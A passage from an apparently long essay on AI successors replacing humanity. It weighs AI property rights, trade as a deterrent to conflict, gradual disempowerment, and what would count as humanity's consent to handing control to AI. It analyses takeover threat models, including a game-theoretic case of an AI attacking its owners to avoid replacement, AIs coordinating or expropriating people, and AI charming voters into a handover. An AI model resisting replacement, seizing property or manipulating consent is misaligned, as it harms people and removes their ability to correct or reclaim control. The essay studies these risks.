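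Someone who retires to Portugal has also chosen a country whose record she can check, and she can go home if it starts seizing foreigners' savings. Humanity would have nowhere else to go. The retiree also has savings, while a garment worker in Dhaka who owns no land or shares might have nothing to live on once her job had gone, even if AI successors respected all her property rights. Moravec's plan covers the worker because it pays everyone, but it takes money from the companies every year, and they might resist that more than leaving people's property alone.

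### Why an AI might worry about being next

Hanson didn't say much about why AIs that could easily rob people would keep obeying the law. Katja Grace found the idea unlikely at first, but partly accepted it in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated, and gives two reasons to keep the promise that don't depend on human kindness. First, breaking it is risky, because a plotter has to recruit a majority before anyone reports the plot. Second, even a successful plot leaves its members less protected, because they now belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob a minority.

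Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), develops the second reason into a proposal to let AIs earn wages, make contracts and own things. The argument goes like this:

1. A complex economy needs secure property. Without it, people stop working and investing, and there is little to buy.
2. In future there will be many kinds of AI, some much more capable than others, and they will own property if the law allows it.
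3. If some AIs took everything that humans own, the others would learn that ownership doesn't protect the weak.
4. Each AI can expect newer models to overtake it, so it might be the next victim. An AI too strong to fear this would still need workers and suppliers, who might refuse to work under the threat of theft.
5. So AIs would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone, even if people did no useful work and lived entirely on rent and dividends.

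Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars' worth of property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win the war that followed. They have some affection for Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't do it is that nobody else would feel that their property was safe afterwards. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan's interview with him for the podcast AXRP, he also says that when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops after 1918, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so expropriation can't account for all of the decline.

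The fear of being next resembles one reason people protect the old, which is that they expect to grow old themselves. It applies only to AIs with something to lose, which is why Assadi wants them to own property. An AI that wanted only paper clips could get a job, invest its wages and buy paper clips. It might prefer to seize the world and turn it into paper clips, but a revolution could fail, and an AI with savings would have to consider the risk of losing them.

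Filan was not convinced that AIs would identify with people. An AI that still did useful work could distinguish itself from humans who did none, and support getting rid of only the useless. Assadi answered that the AI would itself be useless one day, and that a rule letting others liquidate the useless is bad for anyone who plans to retire. As with Hendrycks's similar argument, though, an AI that its owners kept upgrading would have much less to fear. Assadi suggested that people might be upgradable too, but Filan thought upgrading would be easier with machines designed for it.

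Assadi also thinks that paying AIs wages would encourage companies to make them safe. A company that had to pay its AIs would recover its training costs only if they willingly handed some of the money back. Filan pointed out that a company able to train an AI to give away its wages could presumably train it not to rob people, and then property rights would add little. Assadi replied that the first AIs may be easy to train this way while later ones drift towards other values, and by then people would need property law.

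### Three conditions on Assadi's argument

Assadi's argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else. It would have no trading partners to frighten and no successor that it hadn't chosen. For this to happen quickly, AI would probably have to improve its own software faster and faster. Assadi uses a model in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Progress explodes if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. He thinks the noisy evidence makes either about equally likely. But he also thinks progress would be harder without extra chips or outside data, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%.

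The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate so well that they act as one. They wouldn't need property rules, which help parties who can't be sure what the others will do. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people but not perfectly. They could still hide what they know from each other, and they might be unable to bind their future selves to a deal. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce a treaty between them, but either could secretly give it a back door.

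His last condition is gradual integration. If humans and AIs spend years working in the same firms and owning shares in the same companies, it becomes hard to take one group's property without disturbing everyone else's. He expects integration to be gradual because AI abilities are uneven. When he was writing, in January 2026, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. This unevenness is a good reason to expect a period when humans and AIs work together, but we can't infer from it how long that period will last, and AI developers are working hard to close these gaps.

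Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be roughly 5 to 10% if governments took his advice and perhaps double that if they didn't. These are guesses, and he works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. Still, even someone this optimistic about AI thinks his own plan would leave a 5 to 10% risk.

### Trade in place of war

Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, but they expect these rights to protect people by a different route. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with the law as it is. A company owns its AI, and if the AI shares only 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to act before it can. They give the conflict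 invented payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In the model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. A treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for some computing time, and if either side failed to deliver, the other could sue. Each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can repeat it indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

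The model doesn't discount future gains relative to present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more rounds before peace became the better choice, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. So if the chance that trade will end is more than about 0.06% per round, attacking is the better choice however many rounds might follow. Peace could therefore withstand a chance of about 20% a year that trade will end if there is one round a day, but only about 0.06% a year if there is one round a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, but whatever they are, peace depends on both sides expecting trade to last.

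Talking to Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agrees that a foreseeable end to trade would be dangerous. If people and AIs both knew that people would have nothing to sell in 2060, each side would have a reason to strike before then, and then a reason to strike before the other did. He also accepts that the model doesn't apply to an AI so strong that it has nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from a deal. He told Filan to be "medium worried".

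Some evidence suggests that trade makes violence less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In another study, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each side could remain useful to the other for the foreseeable future.

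### If people have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein think people could still be useful even if AIs were better at everything. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that hiring someone worse than you at a job can make sense if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In Salib's example, a tax lawyer who charges $2,000 an hour could do her own tax return in 30 minutes, but she would give up $1,000 of work. She does better to hire a tax preparer who takes an hour and charges $300. An AI that cared about finding prime numbers might likewise pay people to sweep around its servers so that it could keep searching.

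But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. If AIs would pay a sweeper only two dollars a day, people could have a comparative advantage in sweeping and still starve. Filan adds that explaining a job to a person might be more trouble for an AI than the job was worth. Unlike the tax lawyer, an AI can also be copied whenever a company has spare computing power, so nobody would hire a sweeper once running another copy was cheaper than feeding a person.

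Assadi avoids this problem because in his version people don't need to sell anything, only to have owned something before their labour lost its value. A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, a post about Salib and Goldstein's paper, asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the authors replied that this depended on whether people kept an advantage in producing something. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever we do, and isn't troubled by it, since a family that keeps its house and shares hasn't been robbed just because somebody else has become much richer.

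### Property that stops at a boundary

AIs might protect one another's property and leave people out. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies this as the main danger, because an obvious line between two groups weakens both reasons for obeying the law. Members of one group who plot to rob the other can expect support from the rest of their group without asking for it. The robbery also sets less of a precedent if it looks like a special case with a natural stopping point. Grace therefore hopes for many different kinds of AI, and mixtures of AI and human, and thinks separate laws for AIs and humans would be terrible.

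Assadi answers that most divisions of this kind never lead to war, and that future coalitions could easily include both humans and AIs. He thinks denying rights to AIs would do more than anything else to unite them against humans, as slavery has united slaves against free people.

Filan pointed out that most people who eat pork don't worry about setting a precedent for how stronger beings might treat them. Assadi replied that people, unlike pigs, can take part in a system of mutual respect. He added that few humans ever expected to meet anything stronger, whereas every AI will know that newer ones are coming. He compared the relationship between people and AIs to the one between a man selling ice cream on a beach and Amazon. The man doesn't understand how Amazon works, but it leaves his money alone because both belong to the same legal system. This is a fair reply about pigs, but the ice-cream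 seller has police and voters on his side who are human, like Amazon's managers.

History has closer parallels in groups that understood property but were denied it. Under English common law, a single woman could own property, but when she married, her money and goods became her husband's, and he took control of her land. Parliament didn't fully change this until 1882. During that time, men's property was among the most secure in the world. Men had no reason to fear losing their own property in the same way, because they would never become wives. If AIs were as sure that they would never become human, they might protect each other's property very well and still exclude us.

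Assadi describes how the Cherokees adopted modern farming and an American-style government at the urging of Thomas Jefferson's administration. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and under Andrew Jackson the federal government took it and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, since other tribes then had no reason to trust the United States and the wars against them became more costly. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar case in Portugal, where the Inquisition pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they had. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business there, as Assadi's theory predicts. The Inquisition continued because it kept the merchants' assets while the rest of the country bore most of the harm.

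So robbing people would have to be bad for the particular AIs that might do it, not just for AIs in general, or others would have to stop them. Filan imagined each AI having a 0.5% chance of trying. With a hundred independent AIs, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one tried, and once one had succeeded the rest would have less reason to hold back. Assadi hoped that the AIs would police one another, but he conceded that taking part of what people own can be rational. He thinks Jefferson's plan to press tribes into giving up most of their land in return for ploughs and training made economic sense, though he doesn't call it just. AI successors might offer people similar terms.

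The worst of his cases is Tasmania, where British colonists nearly wiped out the inhabitants in the nineteenth century. The gap in technology was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. He thinks that by the time AI is that far ahead of us, humans and AI will have shared a legal system for decades. The order of events is therefore very important, because an AI that arrived suddenly would have no stake in human property law, whereas one that had grown up inside that law would have to dismantle it to take our property.

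### An income without a say

Even if all this works and nobody takes anything from anyone, people could keep their houses and dividends and still have no influence on what happens around them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI rebelling or even wanting power.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to function. They think we overlook the second reason because we have never seen a society where it didn't hold. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. If AI does the work, workers stop earning wages, and businesses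 have less reason to produce what those workers want.

Firms would hand decisions to AI to stay competitive. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment would lose business to one that let AI decide in seconds. Strikes would have little effect if AI could replace the strikers. Governments now depend on people who work and pay tax, but a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens. AI could also provide more of the art and even the companionship, so which ideas spread would depend less on what people make and pass on. Governments could use AI to gain far more influence over opinion, making it harder for people to organise.

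These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich by replacing people could spend some of the money persuading governments and the public to allow more of it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's loss of influence would become effectively irreversible.

Moravec's example of the Gulf states is a useful test because their governments rely largely on oil revenue. Their citizens do have high incomes. Kuwait also had an elected parliament with real powers until the emir suspended it in 2024, which was presumably easier because the government didn't need the voters' taxes. The pension scheme has a similar weakness. Moravec says that companies would depend on human customers, but the customers' money would come from taxes on the companies. Shoppers could decide which company did best, but the companies as a group would only get back money they had already paid out, so customers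 would offer little protection if the voters lost control.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share fell from 100% to 2%, people would have twice as much as before, and AIs would direct the other 98%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second because the supply of some things can't grow a hundredfold. AIs might outbid people for land and energy, so a pension might not cover the rent even if it could buy plenty of gadgets.

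Today's pensioners have a great deal of political influence although hardly any government needs their labour, so one could object that usefulness can't be the only source of a say. But pensioners vote alongside younger relatives whose work the government does need and who expect pensions of their own. If everyone were a pensioner, that support would be gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on other grounds, and notes that they share the assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause or a serious accident might give people time to notice what they were losing.

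### Signs of displacement from work

According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of America's national output has gone to paying for labour for over a century. In their scenario, that share drifts towards zero as AI takes over the work. A long, steep fall would therefore be a warning, but not proof, because high profits unrelated to AI could also lower the share.

Layoffs are harder to interpret, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and a count of layoffs misses people who were never hired. In January 2026, Assadi wrote that AIs were nowhere near automating every job. AIs have improved a good deal since then, but as long as firms and governments need most people's work, people keep much of the bargaining power they would need to settle terms.

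### What separates retirement from dispossession

The terms matter because supported retirement and dispossession could look alike for years. In either case, a 45-year-old woman might stop working, receive money every month and spend her days as she liked.

She is retired only if she has a right to the money. If a company pays her because its managers are generous or want good publicity, she has no claim to it when they change their minds. The entitlement also has to cover people who owned nothing when their work lost its value, which property law alone doesn't do. And it has to keep up with the price of land, food and energy, or AIs could take her home by outbidding her for it.

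A right also needs an enforcer that is stronger than whoever owes the debt and independent of them. The old farmers of Scania could go to court if their son stopped delivering the grain. Moravec would build enforcement into the companies' software, while Assadi would leave it to other AIs that feared for their own property. Either might work, but it would be hard to tell in advance. Using both seems safer than relying on one, since a fault in the companies' software wouldn't necessarily affect all the other AIs.

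Someone with a secure income who can't object to anything has still lost her say, and if she lost it against her will, she has been dispossessed. A vote gives her a say only if the result can change what AIs do. It is hard to see who should have a vote. Giving it only to humans draws the sort of line between humans and AIs that Grace warns about. But if AIs could vote too, anyone able to make enough copies of an AI could outvote humanity. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably don't need political rights, which would leave the vote with humans but keep that line.

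People who hand their work over to AI also need a way to take it back. An ordinary pensioner doesn't need to return to work, because younger people can replace whoever is running things badly. If everyone had retired, nobody could do this unless some people still knew how to run power stations, courts and farms, and had the legal right to. Maintaining those skills would be expensive and would probably look pointless most of the time, like paying for an army in peacetime. People might reasonably agree to do without them, but that is different from discovering, when they first want to change something, that they no longer can.

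## Whose consent would be needed

Nobody asks people who are now 45 whether people who are now 15 may succeed them. Parents could be said to have accepted this by having children, but the same 15-year-olds will also succeed people who are childless or who dislike the young. These people can vote against particular changes, but not against having a next generation. If it were wrong in itself to succeed people without their consent, ordinary succession would be wrong too, so a lack of consent can't be enough to make displacement by AI wrong.

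On the natural view, we need people's consent only for things that would otherwise infringe their claims. A surgeon needs her patients' consent to operate because they have a claim against being cut open, but she doesn't need her colleagues' consent to become better at the job than they are, because they have no claim to stay the best. On this view, ordinary succession needs no general consent, since the young mostly take over what the old have sold, resigned from or left behind at death. Displacement does need the consent of the people displaced, because it takes life, property or a say from them while they are alive and still entitled to it.

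### An inheritance, a retirement and a rival bakery

When a mother dies, her son moves into her house. A week earlier he would have needed her permission, but now he doesn't because she no longer holds anything he could take from her. Her will matters because she had a right, while she lived, to decide who got the house. That right had limits she may never have agreed to. In France, for example, an only child is entitled to half of a parent's estate whatever the will says.

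Mandatory retirement is harder to classify. Airline pilots on international routes generally have to stop at 65, and a healthy pilot may think this is unfair. Perhaps she never had a claim to fly at 66, since she knew the rule when she took the job, or perhaps she had one but her passengers' safety outweighed it. Either way, the airline doesn't need her consent to stop her from flying, but it may not cancel the pension she has earned. Countries also disagree about how strong a claim people have to their jobs. Britain abolished its default retirement age in 2011, and employers there now have to justify forcing anyone out because of age.

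If a daughter opens a bakery opposite her mother's and wins all her mother's customers, the mother loses much more than she would if her daughter stole a week's takings. But only the theft would infringe a claim, because the customers never belonged to the mother. The daughter may be unkind, and gratitude might be a reason to open in another street, but she doesn't need her mother's permission.

So the answer gives sensible results in all three cases, but it doesn't tell us which claims people have, and law and custom partly settle that. The bakery is the most worrying case, because AI successors could also push people out of work by being better and cheaper. We accept competition between bakers partly because the loser can find another job or live on benefits funded by other people's work. If AI outcompeted everyone in every trade, neither option would be available in its present form. People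 would then have a much stronger case than one baker does for being owed a living, whether or not anyone wants their work.

### Succession with everyone inside their rights

Some opponents of successionism say that people may defend their place in the world because it is theirs, without proving that the universe is better off with them in it. A critic pointed out that AI developers could apply the same principle. They would build powerful AI because they wanted to, the AIs would pursue their own goals, and people could slowly lose their influence without anyone violating their property rights. The critic argued that we should expect succession if everyone may pursue their own aims.

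Respect for property doesn't rule out succession, as the critic says, but the freedom to pursue one's own aims doesn't include a right to put other people in serious danger. A man who owns his flat still can't store dynamite in it, because his neighbours have claims too. If developers run a real risk of killing people, they owe those people a justification, whether or not anyone dies.

The objection is harder to answer when nobody breaks the law and displacement results from millions of decisions to buy a cheaper service or let software approve a loan. A fishing ground can collapse in the same way, even if every skipper obeys the law. No skipper needed anyone's permission, so nobody can be accused afterwards of fishing without it. Fishing communities can prevent this by agreeing on quotas while there are still fish. People might also need to act jointly and early to protect their say in public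 decisions, and then it matters who is entitled to make the rules.

### Nine in ten vote yes

Suppose all eight billion people voted on whether to hand control of governments, armies and the economy to AI, and 90 per cent said yes while 800 million said no. Whether "humanity" had consented would depend on which kind of consent we mean.

*Individual consent* means that each person affected has agreed. By this standard the 800 million block the handover, and a single refusal would be enough to do so. If each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 people would still refuse. Such a veto preserves the status quo, in which people die every day whom better medicine might have saved. The 7.2 billion could complain that a minority was keeping them from a cure. That complaint has some force, but a patient who wants a risky operation can't insist that the surgeon also perform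 it on everyone else in the ward.

*Majority consent* means that more than half have agreed, or whatever larger share the rules require. An amendment to the United States constitution, for example, needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. Voting is a reasonable way to make joint decisions because people rarely all agree. Still, the people who voted no haven't consented to anything except, perhaps, the voting procedure. The majority's vote gives them a reason to go along with something they rejected, but that reason is weaker for some losses than for others.

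*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious accident victim, but they may not override a conscious patient's refusal because a wiser patient would have agreed. The same objection applies to a supporter of the handover who might argue that the 10% who voted no would say yes if they understood AI better. Hypothetical consent is more useful for checking the yes votes. If many of the 90% would have voted no had they known something that developers kept from them, the result counts for much less.

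*Tacit consent* is agreement that people give through their conduct. John Locke thought that anyone who merely travelled on a country's roads had tacitly agreed to obey its government. David Hume replied that, by the same reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he is free to jump into the sea. If the 800 million use AI at work and at the bank, someone may count that as agreement. But they may have had no practical way to avoid it, and nobody told them that using it would count as agreement. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* distinguishes use from approval in its title.

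### What the majority may impose

Majorities often take things from people, as when they raise taxes, close coal mines or let cheap imports ruin a trade. So the 90% could let AI take over most jobs, including those of people who voted no, provided that everyone who lost an income got enough to live on. They could put AI in charge of air traffic or tax collection. They could even take someone's house to build a power station, as governments do for roads, if they paid a fair price.

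A majority may not kill the people who voted no, enslave them or take what they own without compensation. People's rights against such treatment hold against majorities as well as individuals, and would offer little protection otherwise. Even the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has defended replacing humans with artificial beings, rejects force.

Risk lies somewhere in between. Majorities impose small risks, such as those from traffic, on people who would rather not run them. But if the handover had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among people who had refused would be 80 million. And because the old can rationally accept a higher risk than the young, an elderly electorate might choose a gamble that was foolish for its grandchildren. Governments have conscripted people into wars in which their chance of dying was higher than 10%, usually because they thought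 the country's survival was at stake. A majority might be able to make a similar argument if it faced a deadly plague, but not if it wanted more leisure.

Losing a say is a harder case. Suppose the 7.2 billion appoint an AI to cast their votes, while the 800 million keep their own votes and lose every ballot by nine to one. Minorities lose votes in any democracy, so formally nothing has been taken from the 800 million, but a minority can normally argue with members of the majority and sometimes win them round over the years. Here the majority no longer decides anything, so persuading its members achieves nothing unless they can take their votes back. The 90% may therefore lend their votes to AI, but they have no right to give them away for good, because that would also take away the minority's chance of ever changing the result by persuading them.

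### Children and people not yet born

About two billion people are under 15. In a real referendum they would have no vote, though they would live with the result longest. Parents often consent on their children's behalf, to vaccinations or to a move abroad, and the law generally expects them to act in the child's interest. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults must also hold some rights in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them. For example, a mother may not sign a contract that binds her daughter to one employer for life.

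A permanent handover of control is more like the contract than the school. Waiting until today's children grow up wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be new children by then. The closest thing to a solution is an arrangement that each child can help change as an adult.

People not yet born can't consent to anything, including the laws they will live under. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, because by then, according to the death rates he used, most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead. James Madison objected that the living also inherit benefits from the dead and may owe something in return, and that expiring laws would leave everyone unsure what they owned. Most laws and constitutions have no expiry date. But people born under an old constitution can usually amend it, which makes it easier to accept that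 they never consented to it. A handover to AI could take that remedy away from everyone born after it.

### When AI has made the case for itself

A vote would mean little if AI had tricked people into it. An AI might also undermine consent without lies or threats, because it knew each voter very well and had been her favourite company for ten years. English courts have long dealt with a similar problem. When an old man makes a large gift to an adviser on whom he depends, a court may presume undue influence. The adviser then has to show that the man made up his own mind, often by proving that he had independent advice. The same rule would suit a vote on handing control to AI. The AIs that stood to gain control, and the companies behind them, would have to show that the vote was free, and voters would need advisers independent of both.

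Nobody should dismiss an argument just because it came from an AI, though. It might be sound, and a person who accepts a sound argument has a good reason for her answer. Organisers could test how much the source mattered by choosing some voters at random to hear the case only from other people. If 90% of those who had discussed it with AI said yes, and only 40% of the others did, the gap could be because the AI gave people better information or because it charmed them.

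### A yes that nobody can take back

Even free and well-informed consent may be impossible to withdraw. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A group in control must also be able to keep setting new goals. Control has levels, so people can lose it over details and keep it over what matters more to them. For example, if a city lets AI run its power stations, and the residents later decide that they want cleaner power and can get it, they are still in control in this sense. If they had voted unanimously to hand over everything for good, they would have been in control when they voted but would have lost it afterwards.

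Chin and colleagues also point out that one group can be in control while another has lost it. In a handover to AI, a few company directors might keep the power to redirect the AI after everyone else had given it up. The voters would then have handed control to those directors, even if the ballot said they were handing it to the AI.

People are allowed to consent to irreversible things, such as amputations, but we insist on more care, with second opinions and time to think. John Stuart Mill thought that selling oneself into slavery was different, because it destroys the freedom that gives us a reason to respect people's choices. Giving up all say in future decisions comes close to that, and people who voted to do it would be giving up other people's say as well as their own.

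Opinions can also change quickly. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Rutgers University found that by August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, so the national figure alone would not have shown the change. If Americans had made a permanent decision in either year, it would have outlasted the opinions behind it, perhaps by centuries.

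### Successors whom each generation endorses

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery would accept a very gradual change in what people are, as long as each generation descends from the last and endorses the next, and there is no particular moment when one generation replaces another. Her example is evolution from chimps to humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She rejects that kind of succession however admirable the llamas are.

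Panickssery prefers her own kind as she prefers her own family, without relying on a theory that only biological humans have value, which she agrees would be hard to defend. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter and kinder people. One critic answered that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and rightly work to restrain it. That shows being inborn isn't enough to justify a preference. But wanting one's family to continue doesn't require hurting anyone, so it needs much less defence.

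Her condition is stricter than those of ordinary succession, in which many parents deplore their children's politics or religion and the children take over anyway. The timing of the endorsement also matters. A participant in the same discussion said that he had changed over fifteen years in ways that would have horrified his younger self, who fought the changes for months, and that he now fully endorsed them. People asked before a change may veto improvements, but their approval afterwards proves little, as Carlsmith said about our being glad of the values we ended up with. Panickssery appears to want approval beforehand, which protects existing people better.

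Each generation can also approve of the next even if the first would have been appalled by the tenth. This is less of a problem if the purpose of consent is to protect people's claims, because people share the world with their children and grandchildren, who could rob them, but will never meet the tenth generation.

Panickssery is less certain about faster versions. If a perfect simulation ran her family's future evolution at enormous speed, and everyone in it lived a full life, she thinks it might be fine for the descendants to come out and repopulate the world. She might also edit her own genes, one at a time, into those of a remote descendant, if she could reflect on and approve each step. She says this has little to do with the systems AI researchers are trying to build. Those systems would fail her test at the first step, because there would be no generations of people between us and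 them.

### Giving AI its rights one at a time

The psychologist Lucius Caviola has described how people might give up control without deciding to. He distinguishes willing digital servants, which could have good and bad experiences but are content to be owned, from self-determining digital minds, which want freedom and rights. Companies might build self-determining minds because some customers would find a companion with no wishes of its own inauthentic. People who had grown fond of these minds might grant them protection from harm, then wages and property, and eventually the vote. Copies of these minds could then outvote humanity. Caviola calls his article highly uncertain and speculative.

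He also thinks such minds might replace people even if they shared human values, because they might, like the utility monster, get far more happiness than people do from the same resources. Respect for their ancestors or for the law might keep them from doing so.

In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 51 of the 67 participants estimated what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after someone created the first one. The median answer was 60%, though participants disagreed considerably. They thought people might come to believe because of emotional attachment, media hype, and the AIs' command of language and advanced abilities. They also expected about half of citizens to support basic protection from harm for digital minds by then, and about a third to support wider civil rights.

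People in this story would have agreed to every step, perhaps for excellent reasons, without agreeing to the outcome. Similarly, someone who lends a friend a key, and later a room, hasn't given away the house. But if digital minds have claims, people may owe them some of these rights, and inconvenience alone doesn't justify withholding what is owed. So human consent can't be the only thing that counts.

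Caviola suggests separate jurisdictions as a solution. Humans could govern Earth, and digital minds could govern themselves in the rest of the accessible universe. Each group could visit and trade with the other, but not vote in its territory. A similar arrangement might suit the 800 million who voted no, who could keep a territory under human government. Such an arrangement would last only as long as the stronger side respected the border. It also wouldn't settle every disagreement, since someone who believes it is cruel to have children without enhancing them would still object if this happened only on Earth.

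### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have mostly asked whether companies should build very powerful AI, not whether people would let it take over. The most detailed figures on superhuman AI come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In it, 64% said developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 17% chose "never" and another 40% wanted a halt until developers could prove it safe and controllable. The reasons against advanced AI that respondents rated highest were the risks of extinction, of people becoming enfeebled, and of a few people or companies gaining too much power.

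The institute campaigns on these issues, so readers may distrust its wording. But its fuller analysis, Future of Life Institute (2025), reports that majorities saw the benefits of advanced AI as good reasons to develop it. Most of the opposition to expert-level AI was also conditional. Those 40% might change their minds if someone proved that the AI was safe and controllable, but that wouldn't mean they agreed to let it take control.

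Other surveys point the same way. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, surveyed 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023. They found that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings. These figures are from before the recent leaps in ability, but newer polls show no sign that people have relaxed:

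- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten want their government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

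CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), they also have little confidence in either major party to manage it. That makes it awkward to treat an election result as their consent.

These answers suggest that a vote on giving AI control now would have a result closer to the opposite of the imaginary referendum's. But they all come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. A handover would also affect the rice farmer in Laos, and an American majority can't consent for her.

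### Public buy-in and promises of human control

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes companies for going ahead without "broad public consent". By the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the political left and right. The statement doesn't define strong buy-in. It could mean 51% of Americans or 90% of people worldwide, with or without protection for the other 10%.

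In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far it may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should go beyond human intelligence. But the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Even a sincere and valuable promise from a company doesn't give the public a way to refuse.

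The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to a parliamentary committee on the same day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks, and independent experts would check their work. Elected governments at least answer to voters, though several G20 members don't hold free elections.

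Burnham's principle is stricter than a demand for consent. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow development if the public came to want it, but the "always" in Burnham's principle would forbid people from handing over control even if everyone agreed. There is a good case for such a rule while nobody knows how to make a handover reversible, just as courts refuse to enforce slavery contracts. The rule would be harder to justify if people could take control back, and later generations could reasonably ask to revise it.

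There may not be much time to set up a way of asking people, and a referendum takes months to organise even in one country. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of a committee session published by one of its members, the prime minister reads from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute says that companies are already using AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this is speeding up development, and that nobody knows how far the process will go.

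## Replacement in which nobody is killed or forced

Suppose people stop having children this year. Nobody forbids births, and each couple has its own reasons. A girl who is 15 now grows up, works for a while, retires on a secure income and dies at 85 in a hospital run by AI successors. About 120 years from now, the last human dies of old age and the AIs continue without humans.

The case of a childless last generation involves none of the shortened lives, stolen houses or ignored refusals that made other kinds of displacement objectionable. It is close to what some successionists want. Chin and colleagues note that some of them explicitly oppose harming people but remain open to digital species replacing humanity. Anyone who still objects needs a reason that doesn't depend on early death, theft or force.

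### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

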